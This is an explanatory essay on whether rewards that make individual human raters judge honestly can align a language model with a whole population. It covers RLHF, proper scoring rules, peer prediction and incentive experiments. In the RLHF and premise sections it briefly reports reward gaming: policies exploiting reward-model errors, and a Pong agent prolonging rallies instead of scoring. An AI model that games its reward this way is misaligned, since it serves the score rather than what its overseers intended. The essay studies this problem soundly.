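# Can incentives that align one person scale to a whole population?

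## The question and the argument behind it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals people want it to. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work on it partly by asking people which of two answers is better and then training the model to give answers like the ones they pick. This only helps if those people judge honestly, and a well-chosen reward can give them a reason to. But a reward that works for one person judging one claim may not work for the whole population that lives with the result. Finding out whether it does draws on economics, voting theory and psychology as much as on computer science.

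An experiment with news headlines shows the one-person case. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) asked 462 American adults to judge the accuracy of 16 political headlines each. Half of the headlines were true. One of the false ones said the White House chef had quit because Donald Trump had eaten only fast food for six months. Half of the participants could earn up to a dollar depending on how many headlines they got right, and the rest were offered no bonus. The group with the bonus got 11.01 right on average, only about half a headline more than the other group's 10.43. But people with the bonus judged 52% of the true headlines that suited the other party accurate, compared with 38% without it, and their tendency to believe their own side's headlines over the other side's was 31% smaller.

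A participant's verdict on the chef affected only her own bonus. Suppose instead that a developer uses her verdict to train a language model, and that a million people later ask the model about the news. Most of them have never met her, and many vote for the other party. Others never use the model but live among people who do. Her honesty still matters, but whether the result is good for all these people also depends on whether she resembles them, how the developer combines her verdict with those of people who disagreed, and whether she would still answer honestly if she thought the model could sway an election.

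### The terms

A rater is a person, paid or unpaid, whose judgment of a claim or an answer feeds into a decision or a training process. One paid rater, Levario, was among the first 25 "super raters" at the contractor GlobalLogic to work on Google's AI products, and he often graded and rewrote AI responses (The Nation, 2025). Futurism reports that GlobalLogic's raters earn $16 to $21 an hour. A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Levario still counts as a rater on that account, because a company that measures its products presumably acts on what it finds.

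A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports into payments, an outcome, or both. The headline experiment turned reports into payments only. An election turns reports into an outcome without paying voters. Training a model on raters' verdicts does both, since the raters get wages and everyone else gets the model.

A preference is a person's ranking of options by what she wants, while a judgment is her view of whether a claim is true or an answer is good. The two can easily differ. A Democrat may want an embarrassing story about Trump to be true and still judge it false. Machine-learning papers tend to blur the distinction by calling raters' data "preferences" even when the raters were asked to judge quality on someone else's behalf.

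An aggregation rule, such as majority voting or averaging scores, turns many people's rankings or judgments into one. The choice of rule can decide the winner. If three raters score answer A at 6, 6 and 1, and answer B at 5, 5 and 9, two of the three prefer A, but B has the higher average.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to train a model on raters' judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with a single "human overseer" in the formal set-up. The overseer watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one. After 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do backflips, which are hard to specify with a formula. The researchers who wanted the backflip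 gave this feedback themselves, so nobody had to ask on whose behalf the robot was learning.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors served as raters. The model is old by now, but the training stages are still standard. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that examines training through the theory of voting, describes much the same sequence.

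Contractors first wrote sample answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained a starting model on them. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, each a rater's choice of the better of two answers.

From the comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices according to this formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

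P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. The predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. For each comparison, the reward model's training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If she picked the answer with a one-point lead, the loss is 0.31. If she picked the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the scores further toward her choice.

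The formula has no term for which rater made the choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. When raters disagree, a single score must represent all of them, so fitting it amounts to applying a rule for combining their preferences. Under ideal conditions, it ranks answers the same way as the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method.

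The last stage needs no raters. The model under training, which engineers call the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can drive the policy toward answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In its simplest form, training then maximises the average of

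r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model does. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the policy has become four times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer loses 0.69 points.

The weaker the penalty, the more training amplifies differences in score. If training reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), apart from a common rescaling. When one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore grows by a factor of about 7 if β is 0.5, and about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors in combining raters' judgments that look minor in the scores can grow large at this stage.

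*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also covers methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but depend just as much on raters.

### Direct and social alignment

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. They did not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly.

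Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give names to the two things that this admission separates. Direct alignment is an AI system's doing what its operator or user wants, whatever that does to others. Social alignment is its serving the wider group its actions affect. (The first term has nothing to do with "direct alignment algorithms", which is what engineers call DPO and its relatives.)

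Their examples show the difference. Ted builds a program that screens job applicants. He leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias, but the program infers it from names, addresses and schools and still makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network. He learns that it has sharply increased political polarisation but leaves it running. This is a failure of social rather than direct alignment, because the system does what Mark wanted.

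Korinek and Balwit also describe a version in which the polarisation dismays Mark. They count this version as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The two versions can involve identical software and identical harm, and differ only in what the operator wants.

Anyone who hands a task to an AI system has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. A developer who aims at social alignment has to do the same, but working out the goal becomes a different kind of job because the goal no longer belongs to one person. *Aligned with Whom?* describes an ideal case, meant as a benchmark rather than a plan, in which this difference would vanish. If society had a complete ranking of all the choices relevant to the system, and itself built and controlled the system, then social alignment would be direct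 alignment with society as the operator. Korinek and Balwit add that a perfectly altruistic operator could achieve the same, but only if she read society's wishes correctly, since otherwise she would become a dictator.

### The argument in seven premises

There is a tempting way to get from one kind of alignment to the other. A developer can pay a person to judge honestly, training can turn honest judgments into a model's behaviour, and so, with enough people, the developer should end up with a model that serves everybody. Written out, the inference needs seven premises:

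1. Some reward gets a person to judge honestly.
2. Her judgment expresses her values.
3. A population has values that a system could match.
4. Some rule leads from single judgments to those values.
5. The raters stand for the population, and they stay honest when the result matters to them.
6. A system trained on the signal serves what its designers meant the signal to measure.
7. What is good in each exchange is good for everyone together.

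The conclusion is that incentives that align a system with one person can also align it with a population. If a premise fails, the argument no longer supports this conclusion, although the conclusion could still be true for another reason. Most of the premises can also hold for only some questions or groups.

The argument needs Premise 1 because every later stage relies on what raters report, and rewards can change what they report. In a second experiment, Rathje and colleagues offered some participants up to a dollar for identifying which headlines their own party would like, plus a bonus for accuracy. Each participant's score was the number of true headlines they called true minus the number of false headlines they called true. Participants offered both payments averaged 2.42, compared with 3.01 for those offered only the accuracy bonus. If raters earn more by pleasing their allies than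 by being right, some of the resulting errors will end up in the training data.

Honest reports are still not enough, because an honest verdict on a headline may reveal little about what the rater cares about. The argument therefore needs premise 2 to get from her verdicts to her values. A similar problem arises with raters of AI answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. They also asked them to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater following these instructions could honestly favour one answer during training and its rival in the final evaluations.

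Premise 3 supplies a target. Each of a million people may have clear values, but a system can match the values of the whole group only if there is something for it to match, such as the complete ranking in Korinek and Balwit's ideal case. Without such a target, a developer could please many people and still have no standard for judging whether she had served the population.

A target is useful only if the developer can reach it from the data. The data here are comparisons, which record which answer a rater picked but not how much she cared. A population might therefore have values that no rule for combining comparisons would reveal. Training uses some such rule, whether or not anyone chose it, and premise 4 is that at least one rule reaches the target.

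Premise 5 rules out two problems. The first is that forty honest contractors may differ from the people who will use the model, in which case even a perfect rule would produce the wrong group's values. The second is that the stakes change. The participant in the headline experiment could not affect what anyone else believed about the chef, but a rater who expects her verdicts to shape what a model tells people about taxes or abortion has something to gain by exaggerating. A bonus that kept her honest before may no longer be enough.

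Even if the signal is as good as anyone could ask, the argument still needs premise 6 to connect a high score with a good answer, because the final stage of training optimizes the policy for a score without human raters. Christiano and colleagues found a simple case where this connection failed. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

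Finally, raters compare answers to one prompt at a time. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters could not see the setting in which a prompt or an answer would appear. They also could not see the combined effect of a million such answers. Each of Mark's users may enjoy what the system recommends, while the polarisation affects people who never opened the site. Economists call this an externality, an effect of an exchange on people who took no part in it. Premise 7 excludes such cases. Without it, a system could serve every user well in every conversation and still leave the population worse off.

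## How one person can be rewarded for honest judgment

The first premise, that some reward gets a person to judge honestly, is easiest to defend for claims that events later settle, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The simplest reward is a fixed sum for every correct verdict, much like the bonus in the headline experiment. Someone who wants the money should call a claim true whenever she thinks it more likely true than false. Her verdict is then honest, but it is the same whether she is 51% or 99% sure.

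An employer could ask her for a probability instead. Suppose he pays q dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − q dollars if it turns out false, where q is the probability she reports. If she thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true, she expects 0.3 + 0.4q dollars, so she does best by exaggerating and reporting 100%.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, removes the temptation by penalising the square of the error. One version pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − q² dollars if it is false. A person who believes the claim with probability p then expects

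p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which costs her nothing when q equals p. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects 79 cents from reporting 70%, 75 cents from reporting either 50% or 90%, and 70 cents from reporting 100%.

Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if a truthful report is the only one that maximises the expected payment. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists two other well-known examples, including the logarithmic rule, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An employer can multiply all the payments by a positive number, or add a constant, without changing which report is best, and so can pay enough to make the work worthwhile.

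He may need to, because a small lie costs her very little. Under the Brier rule above, reporting 75% when she believes 70% lowers her average payment by a quarter of a cent. The proof also assumes that every extra cent is worth the same to her. Many people would rather have a safe payment than a gamble with the same average, and under the Brier rule they can make their payment safer by reporting closer to 50%, where it is 75 cents whatever happens. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, she does best by reporting about 65% when she believes 70%. An employer can avoid this problem by paying in lottery tickets for a single prize, because her chance of winning then rises in proportion to her score.

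### Claims that nobody settles

Many judgments can't be scored against an outcome. Miller and his co-authors describe several reasons. A product's quality may have no objective measure, or only its owner may know how often it breaks down. The outcome may arrive too late to motivate anyone. It may also depend on the judgment, as when an admissions committee member who predicts that a student won't get in can make that come true by vetoing him. A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually has no outcome to wait for either.

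An obvious substitute is to pay two raters when they give the same answer, a scheme known as output agreement. It works when each rater expects the other to give the true answer, but fails when someone has seen something unusual. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for matching gives her a reason to hide what happened.

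Peer prediction, the method that Miller and colleagues propose, rewards a rater for how much her report helps predict other people's reports. In their numerical example, adapted here to restaurants, half of all restaurants are good and half are bad. At a good restaurant 85% of diners get a good meal, compared with 45% at a bad one. A diner who has just had a bad meal suspects that the restaurant is bad, but still thinks there is a 54% chance that another diner had a good meal, so under output agreement she would say "good".

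Under peer prediction, the operator turns a diner's report into a forecast of another diner's report. If she says "bad", the operator enters a 54% chance that the other diner says "good". If she says "good", he enters 71%. He then scores the forecast against the other diner's actual report with the logarithmic rule. After a bad meal, she expects a score of −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. After a good meal, she expects −0.60 if she tells the truth and −0.66 if she lies. Adding a constant to the scores makes the payments positive. She doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic as long as she trusts the operator to do it properly.

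Economists call a mechanism incentive-compatible if each person does best by reporting truthfully. Peer prediction has this property in a limited sense, since a diner does best by being honest if the other diner is honest too. The operator also has to know the 50%, 85% and 45% in advance, or estimate them from old reviews.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, spares the operator that knowledge by asking respondents for it. Each person answers the question and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. Her answer then earns

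ln( share of people who gave it / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it )

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product, so if everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will answer yes, the mean is 20%. If 30% actually answer yes, each yes earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and each no earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. An answer earns a reward when it is more common than people predicted, even if it isn't the most common answer. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so nobody gains by understating how common her own answer will be.

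This favours honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. In the restaurant example, a diner who had a bad meal expects 46% of diners to report one, while a diner who had a good meal expects only 29%. The first diner therefore has reason to think that others underestimate how common bad meals are. With a very large number of diners, she expects to earn about 0.15 by saying "bad" and to lose about 0.19 by saying "good".

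The argument holds only if there are many respondents, so that no single answer shifts the shares much. It also requires a common prior, meaning that people start with the same beliefs and differ only because of what they have seen since. That is a reasonable idealisation for diners but a poor one for Democrats and Republicans judging a headline about Trump. If two people start with different ideas of what the public thinks, the same opinion may be surprisingly common to one and surprisingly rare to the other.

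*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, calls the assumption that participants share a common prior the biggest barrier to practical use. Its main theoretical result is that peer prediction can remain incentive-compatible when participants' priors differ, if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. This helps an operator who can recruit such a pool, but choosing two raters from opposing parties is not enough.

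### When everyone gives the same empty answer

All these methods make honesty a good strategy when others are honest, but other patterns can also be stable. Suppose every diner says "good" regardless of the meal. Under the peer-prediction payments above, each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is more than the average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. A diner who says "bad" while the others say "good" earns −0.62, so no one gains by switching, even though the answers reveal nothing about the meal. Diners can settle on this pattern without talking to each other if "good" is the first answer that comes to mind.

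One reply is to reward correlation between raters instead of bare agreement, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes. A simple version pays two diners a dollar when they agree about the same restaurant and takes back a dollar when their answers about two different restaurants agree. If everyone always says "good", the payment and the deduction cancel, so they earn nothing. Honest diners in the example agree 62.5% of the time about the same restaurant and 54.5% of the time about different ones, so they earn 8 cents on average. A diner who had a bad meal expects to gain 11 cents by saying so and to lose 11 cents by lying.

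The truth serum has its own partial defence against everybody giving the same empty answer. If everybody says yes and predicts that everybody will, each answer scores ln 1, which is zero. In the example with 30% and 20%, the answers score an average of 0.03. But the predictions, which were wrong, lose an average of 0.03, so the total is zero again if the operator weights both scores equally. The group as a whole scores higher for honesty than for the empty answer only if he gives the prediction score less weight.

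Employers often prefer to pay a lump-sum bonus to anyone who scores above some mark, which causes a different problem. Scoring rules that reward honesty on average can then fail badly. Suppose the restaurant operator pays a bonus for any peer-prediction score above −0.5. A diner who honestly reports a bad meal scores either −0.62 or −0.78, so she never gets the bonus, whereas she would get it 54% of the time by lying.

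Zhang and his co-authors therefore ask for a stronger guarantee. Honesty should give at least as good a chance of clearing the cut-off as any other strategy, wherever the cut-off is set. They observe that no existing peer-prediction mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and propose one that does for questions with two possible answers, which include pairwise comparisons but not long written assessments.

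### The cost of rewarding the majority

Honest judgment usually takes work, so a reward for agreeing with others has to make that work more worthwhile than guessing. The political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall quantify this problem in *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, an analysis for a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In many cryptocurrency projects, token holders vote on how to run the project. Some projects want to pay those who vote with the majority, hoping voters will then study the question. X's Community Notes, a crowd-sourced fact-checking programme, also rewards raters for matching the eventual verdict, but with standing rather than money.

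In the model, everyone starts out believing that option A is right with probability q, which is above one half. A voter can spend k dollars on research, which tells her the right answer for certain. If the others do their research as well, she then votes with the majority and collects the payment P. If she skips the research and votes for A, she still collects P with probability q. She does the research only if P − k is at least qP, and so only if

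P ≥ k / (1 − q)

In the example, a project wants votes from three of five token holders, two of them informed, and q is 0.6. The project doesn't know anyone's research cost and can't base a voter's pay on the cost she reports, since she would overstate it. Instead, it uses the third-lowest research cost among the holders, $11, and pays each informed voter 11/0.4 = $27.50. The third voter gets $16.50 just for voting, because otherwise she would claim to have done research and guess. The project pays $71.50 in total to cover $23 of actual costs.

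Part of the excess comes from getting people to reveal their costs. The project would have to pay $58 for that even if it could see who had done the research. That share of the excess shrinks quickly as the answer becomes more obvious. At q = 0.9, the formula requires $110 for each informed voter and $319 altogether, and the cost grows without limit as q approaches one. Payments must also rise if research doesn't always lead to the majority's side. If it led there only 80% of the time in the original example, the two informed voters would need $55 each.

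The scheme can also fail however much it pays. Bueno de Mesquita and Hall show that there is always a second equilibrium in which no one does research, because a voter who expects the others to guess gains nothing by finding the right answer. If voters can see earlier votes, late voters can also copy the leading side. A company that pays people to rate AI answers has the same problem, since it can't see whether a rater read both answers or guessed which one her colleagues would pick.

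### What happens when researchers pay for accuracy

Experiments show how much a reward changes people's behavior in practice, when they may not want the money or understand the rule as the theory assumes. The experiment with news headlines was the first of four, with 3,364 American participants in all, and the accuracy bonus helped in every one. In the second, with 998 people, the bonus raised the average number of true headlines called true, minus false headlines called true, from 2.02 to 3.01. It also helped in the third, whose 921 participants were recruited to match the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party.

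In the first two experiments, the gain came mainly from how people judged true news that suited the other party. The bonus did not significantly change their judgments of false news in either experiment. It also did not reliably change what people were willing to share. In the first experiment, people with the bonus said they would share a slightly better mix of headlines, but this effect disappeared in the next two.

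Participants might have just guessed what a fact-checker would say. To test this, the researchers gave some of the 983 people in the fourth experiment a short text instead of money. It explained that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories harms one's reputation, and it promised feedback on their answers. These participants accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the group with neither text nor bonus and 49% in the group with the bonus. This makes guessing a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the promised feedback also depended on someone else's answer key. Greater accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean greater honesty, since a participant who does better with a bonus may have stopped holding back what she believed or may have read more carefully.

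Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024), in *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, avoided partisan topics and compared money with cheaper incentives. They showed each of 3,999 British residents one of ten Facebook-style posts about science, half of them scientifically valid, and asked for a rating of its validity. They scored each rating's accuracy from 1 to 6, where random answers would average 3.5. The control group averaged 3.87. People told that about seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly averaged 4.01. People whose fee doubled for a correct answer averaged 4.22, roughly twice as far above random as the control group.

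A fourth group learned that later participants would see their ratings and rely on them, much as a conscientious AI rater might tell herself that other people will depend on her work. The group's average of 3.95 wasn't significantly better than the control group's.

Only the bonus led more people to look things up, for instance by checking a claim on other websites, and it raised their share by four percentage points. People who looked things up scored about half a point higher. If an extra 4% of people gained half a point, the average would rise by 0.02 points, but the bonus group's lead was 0.35. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps closer attention to the post. Even with the bonus, 85% reported using neither of the search techniques the researchers asked about.

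Approval from other people can also work as a reward. Globig and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, first had 106 Americans react to 100 posts, half of them false, using "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust" buttons. People's use of the trust and distrust buttons distinguished true posts from false ones much more than their use of the like and dislike buttons did. New participants then decided which of the same posts to share, and some of them saw how many reactions each shared post received. Those who saw trust or distrust counts shared true posts at a rate 18 percentage points higher than false ones. The gap was about 8 points both for those who saw like or dislike counts and for those who saw no reactions.

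Ordinary users supplied the reward here, without fact-checkers. It improved sharing because most users could tell true posts from false ones reasonably well and the new buttons prompted them to do so. The second group saw counts collected from the first group but believed they were live, so the experiment doesn't show what happens once people give trust strategically.

### Paying and checking people who rate AI answers

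These experiments had an answer key, or at least posts that someone could check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a developer who asks raters which of two chatbot answers is better often has neither. Two careful raters may prefer different answers. The developer also can't judge a rater by the finished model, because training combines her comparisons with those of many others.

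In their model, a rater reads the answers carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The usual way to estimate η is to have an expert check a sample of her work. But if the population splits evenly on a question, a careful rater's choice looks just like a coin flip to anyone else. On three of the four datasets they examined, an expert needs to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to tell careful work from careless work with reasonable confidence, even if he knows exactly how the population divides on each one. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is so much checking that the company might as well hire the experts to do the rating.

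One proposal is to ask the rater some questions twice and check whether the answers match. If careful raters always repeat their answers, someone who reads every pair of responses will match 100% of the time, and someone who reads 80% of the pairs and guesses on the rest will match 90% of the time. Nobody has to decide which answer is right. However, this calculation assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one would get a perfect score.

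Another approach is to hide "golden questions" with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, show that this test improves slowly as it gets longer. If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging her would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions. But a longer test also makes it safer for her to ease off until she is only just good enough to pass, and luck still matters close to the pass mark. With this effect included, the uncertainty in the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n golden questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a little more than half.

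Pay that rises steadily with the measured quality of a worker's output does better than a single bonus for reaching a pass mark. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, when pay rises with measured quality, the employer's loss from not observing quality directly falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut the loss to about a quarter.

Golden questions work best when their answers are clear and raters can't distinguish them from the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using the comparisons that an existing reward model is most certain about. In a trial with 90 raters, they tested these questions against the more familiar kind, an instruction to select a particular option. Raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on their other comparisons than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger for the questions chosen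 with the reward model. The trial shows that golden questions can identify better raters, but not that a bonus makes raters better.

The first premise is weakest when the answer to a question is contested. Questions with clear answers catch a rater who isn't reading, but they reveal little about how she judges contested ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that she may have reason to misreport her judgment to influence the model.

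Unpaid users are harder still to check. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which she prefers, and nothing happens to her if she clicks at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the company can't plant questions with known answers among her own queries or ask her to rate everything twice. They propose drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model and measuring how often she picks the stronger model's answer. If the stronger model gives the better answer 70% of the time, an attentive user should choose its answer about 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The company would then train only on the attentive users' choices.

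But a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time might be reading every word and finding it only slightly better for her purposes. Or she might prefer it whenever she pays attention, but pay attention only a fifth of the time and otherwise choose at random. Cai and Li acknowledge that the choices alone can't distinguish these cases, and their main analysis assumes that the stronger model is equally likely to suit every user. Where that is false, the filter will discard some honest people because their tastes are unusual.

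## What a rewarded judgment expresses: a fact, a forecast, a wish or a value

The second premise is that a rater's honest judgment expresses her values. But a rater can, for example, answer a question about a local tax honestly without expressing her values.

Suppose a town plans to charge every home $120 a year to keep its evening buses running. A resident asks a chatbot whether to vote for the levy. The chatbot says yes, because the levy will cut traffic on the main road by a tenth. The rater who approves or rejects this answer owns a home in the town and drives to work. Her verdict could report any of four things:

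| What she reports | Her view | Her verdict | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The buses carry too few people to cut traffic by a tenth | Reject | A traffic count |
| A forecast | Most other raters like buses and will approve | Approve | The other raters' verdicts |
| A wish | She would rather keep the $120 | Reject | Perhaps what she would pay to avoid the levy |
| A value | People without cars should be able to get home at night | Approve | Nothing that everyone accepts |

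Suppose one person rejects a chatbot's answer because she doubts its traffic figure, and a colleague rejects it because he doesn't want to pay. The training data contain two identical rejections. If the chatbot drops the traffic claim, she may approve the new answer and he won't. The developer couldn't have predicted this from their verdicts.

A scoring rule can reward a correct report of the fact once someone has counted the cars, and a payment for matching other raters rewards an accurate forecast of their answers. The truth serum could in principle reward an honest report of a wish or a value, since it doesn't need an outcome to check the report against. But it rewards an honest answer to whatever question the rater thinks she is answering. If half the raters think "Is this a good answer?" is about accuracy and the other half think it is about the tax, the results will mix honest answers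 to two different questions.

### What raters think they are answering

Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely say which kind of report they want. He describes three roles a rater might have. She might extend the designers' judgments to cases they have no time to judge. She might supply evidence, either about facts or about what her community thinks. Or she might have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as part of a representative sample of the public.

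Small changes in a question's wording can suggest different roles for the rater. She is supposed to imitate the designers when asked "Which best fits company policy?", make a forecast when asked "Would most people find this offensive?", and state a fact when asked "Given what you know, is this true?" Coyne suggests that a rater who says which answer she prefers may be exercising authority. Her $120 may also influence her answer.

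A judgment's role also determines what disagreement means. If 60 of 100 raters say the levy will cost $120 and 40 say it won't, a developer can reasonably go with the majority and treat the rest as mistaken. But when 60 of 100 find an answer offensive, the 60% is itself the finding, and recording only "offensive" discards the proportion. The importance of expertise also depends on the judgment's role. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) contrasts medical labelling, where it would be unreasonable to use people without medical training, with setting community norms, where every member's view is important.

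InstructGPT's designers wanted raters to judge answers as the designers themselves would. Coyne notes that the designers tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. So a rater who reports her own values about the levy is making a mistake under this design. Yet the instructions told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear by whose standard. Coyne thinks such instructions, which are common, may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

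In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that people label the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the objects break a rule about those facts. For example, someone may agree that a comment is rude without thinking that it breaks a ban on rude comments. Models trained on the factual labels made notable errors when used to judge whether rules were broken. A developer therefore can't assume that reliable verdicts on facts also show what people would permit.

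### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) proposes futarchy, a form of government built on this division. Voters say what they want, and elected representatives oversee a measure of national welfare that reflects it. Speculators then bet on which policies will raise the measure, and the government adopts those the betting favours.

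The town could try a small version. Its voters might choose an index that gives equal weight to household income and to how easily residents can reach a job, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Traders would then bet on the value of the index in two years' time if the levy passes, and separately on its value if the levy fails. After the decision, the town would cancel the bets about the option it didn't choose. Suppose the traders expect these scores:

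| | Income | Access to jobs | Index with equal weights | Index with 80% on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the levy | 70 | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| With the levy | 66 | 60 | 63 | 64.8 |

The town adopts the levy if the weights are equal, but rejects it on the same forecasts if income gets 80% of the weight. A trader can make money by knowing more about buses than other traders, but not by knowing the right weights, because no later event can settle a bet on them. Rewarding accuracy in this proposal therefore settles what the levy will do, but not whether its effects are worth having.

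Hanson accepts this limit. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he described democracy as a system that combines values and information. He thinks it handles information badly, and wants to reform that part without changing how it handles values.

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily. A voter may put access to jobs in the index because she believes that work makes people happy. If she is wrong, her vote on values contains a factual error that no trader has a reason to correct. The town could replace access to jobs with happiness, but voters would then need a view on what happiness is and how to measure it. Hanson's division still works for any given index, but it doesn't guarantee that the index contains only values.

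### Wanting something and thinking it right

The rater's $120 and her view about people without cars give her opposing reasons, and economists have often called both preferences. Amartya Sen argued against this in *Rational Fools* (1977). If someone tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel sick, Sen calls her motive sympathy, and she will feel better if she succeeds. If the news doesn't affect her own well-being but she tries to stop torture because she thinks it is wrong, Sen calls her motive commitment. Commitment can lead a person to choose something she expects to leave her worse off.

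A defender of the usual approach can define a preference as whatever leads a person to choose, so a homeowner who votes for the levy prefers it, whatever her reason. Sen replied that a single ranking can't be trusted to describe her choices, her welfare and her view of what should happen all at once. The distinction matters when a developer adds up approvals to measure how much good a system does. A rater who approves of the levy out of commitment would count as someone who benefits from it, although she expects to lose $120.

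The philosopher Mark Sagoff made a related distinction between consumers and citizens in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He asked his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few would have visited the wilderness, but nearly all opposed the resort. They wanted a holiday as consumers, but they judged the resort as citizens, by what they thought the country should do with the valley. Sagoff thought that what people will pay is a fair measure of what they want as consumers, but that a citizen's view should be judged by the reasons for it.

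One objection is that citizens can express a view without giving anything up for it, as the students did when they condemned the resort. Some might have changed their minds if saving the valley had cost them $120 each. Charging them would show how much they cared, and might make them think harder. But a rich student could pay more easily than a poor one, and that has no bearing on which of them was right. Raters are in much the same position, since they usually give up nothing for the policies they approve. A developer who asks for their values may get answers that are sincere but given with little thought.

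### Preferences as stand-ins for values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply this kind of criticism to AI training. They argue that a preference is only an ordering of two options. Preferring one option might mean that a person would choose it, likes it more, or thinks it better all things considered. The ordering also leaves out her reasons, which a system would need to predict what she would think of a new option.

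In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, people first evaluate options by several standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weigh these against one another if they can, and only then choose. Sometimes they can't. The paper gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither better without thinking them equally good.

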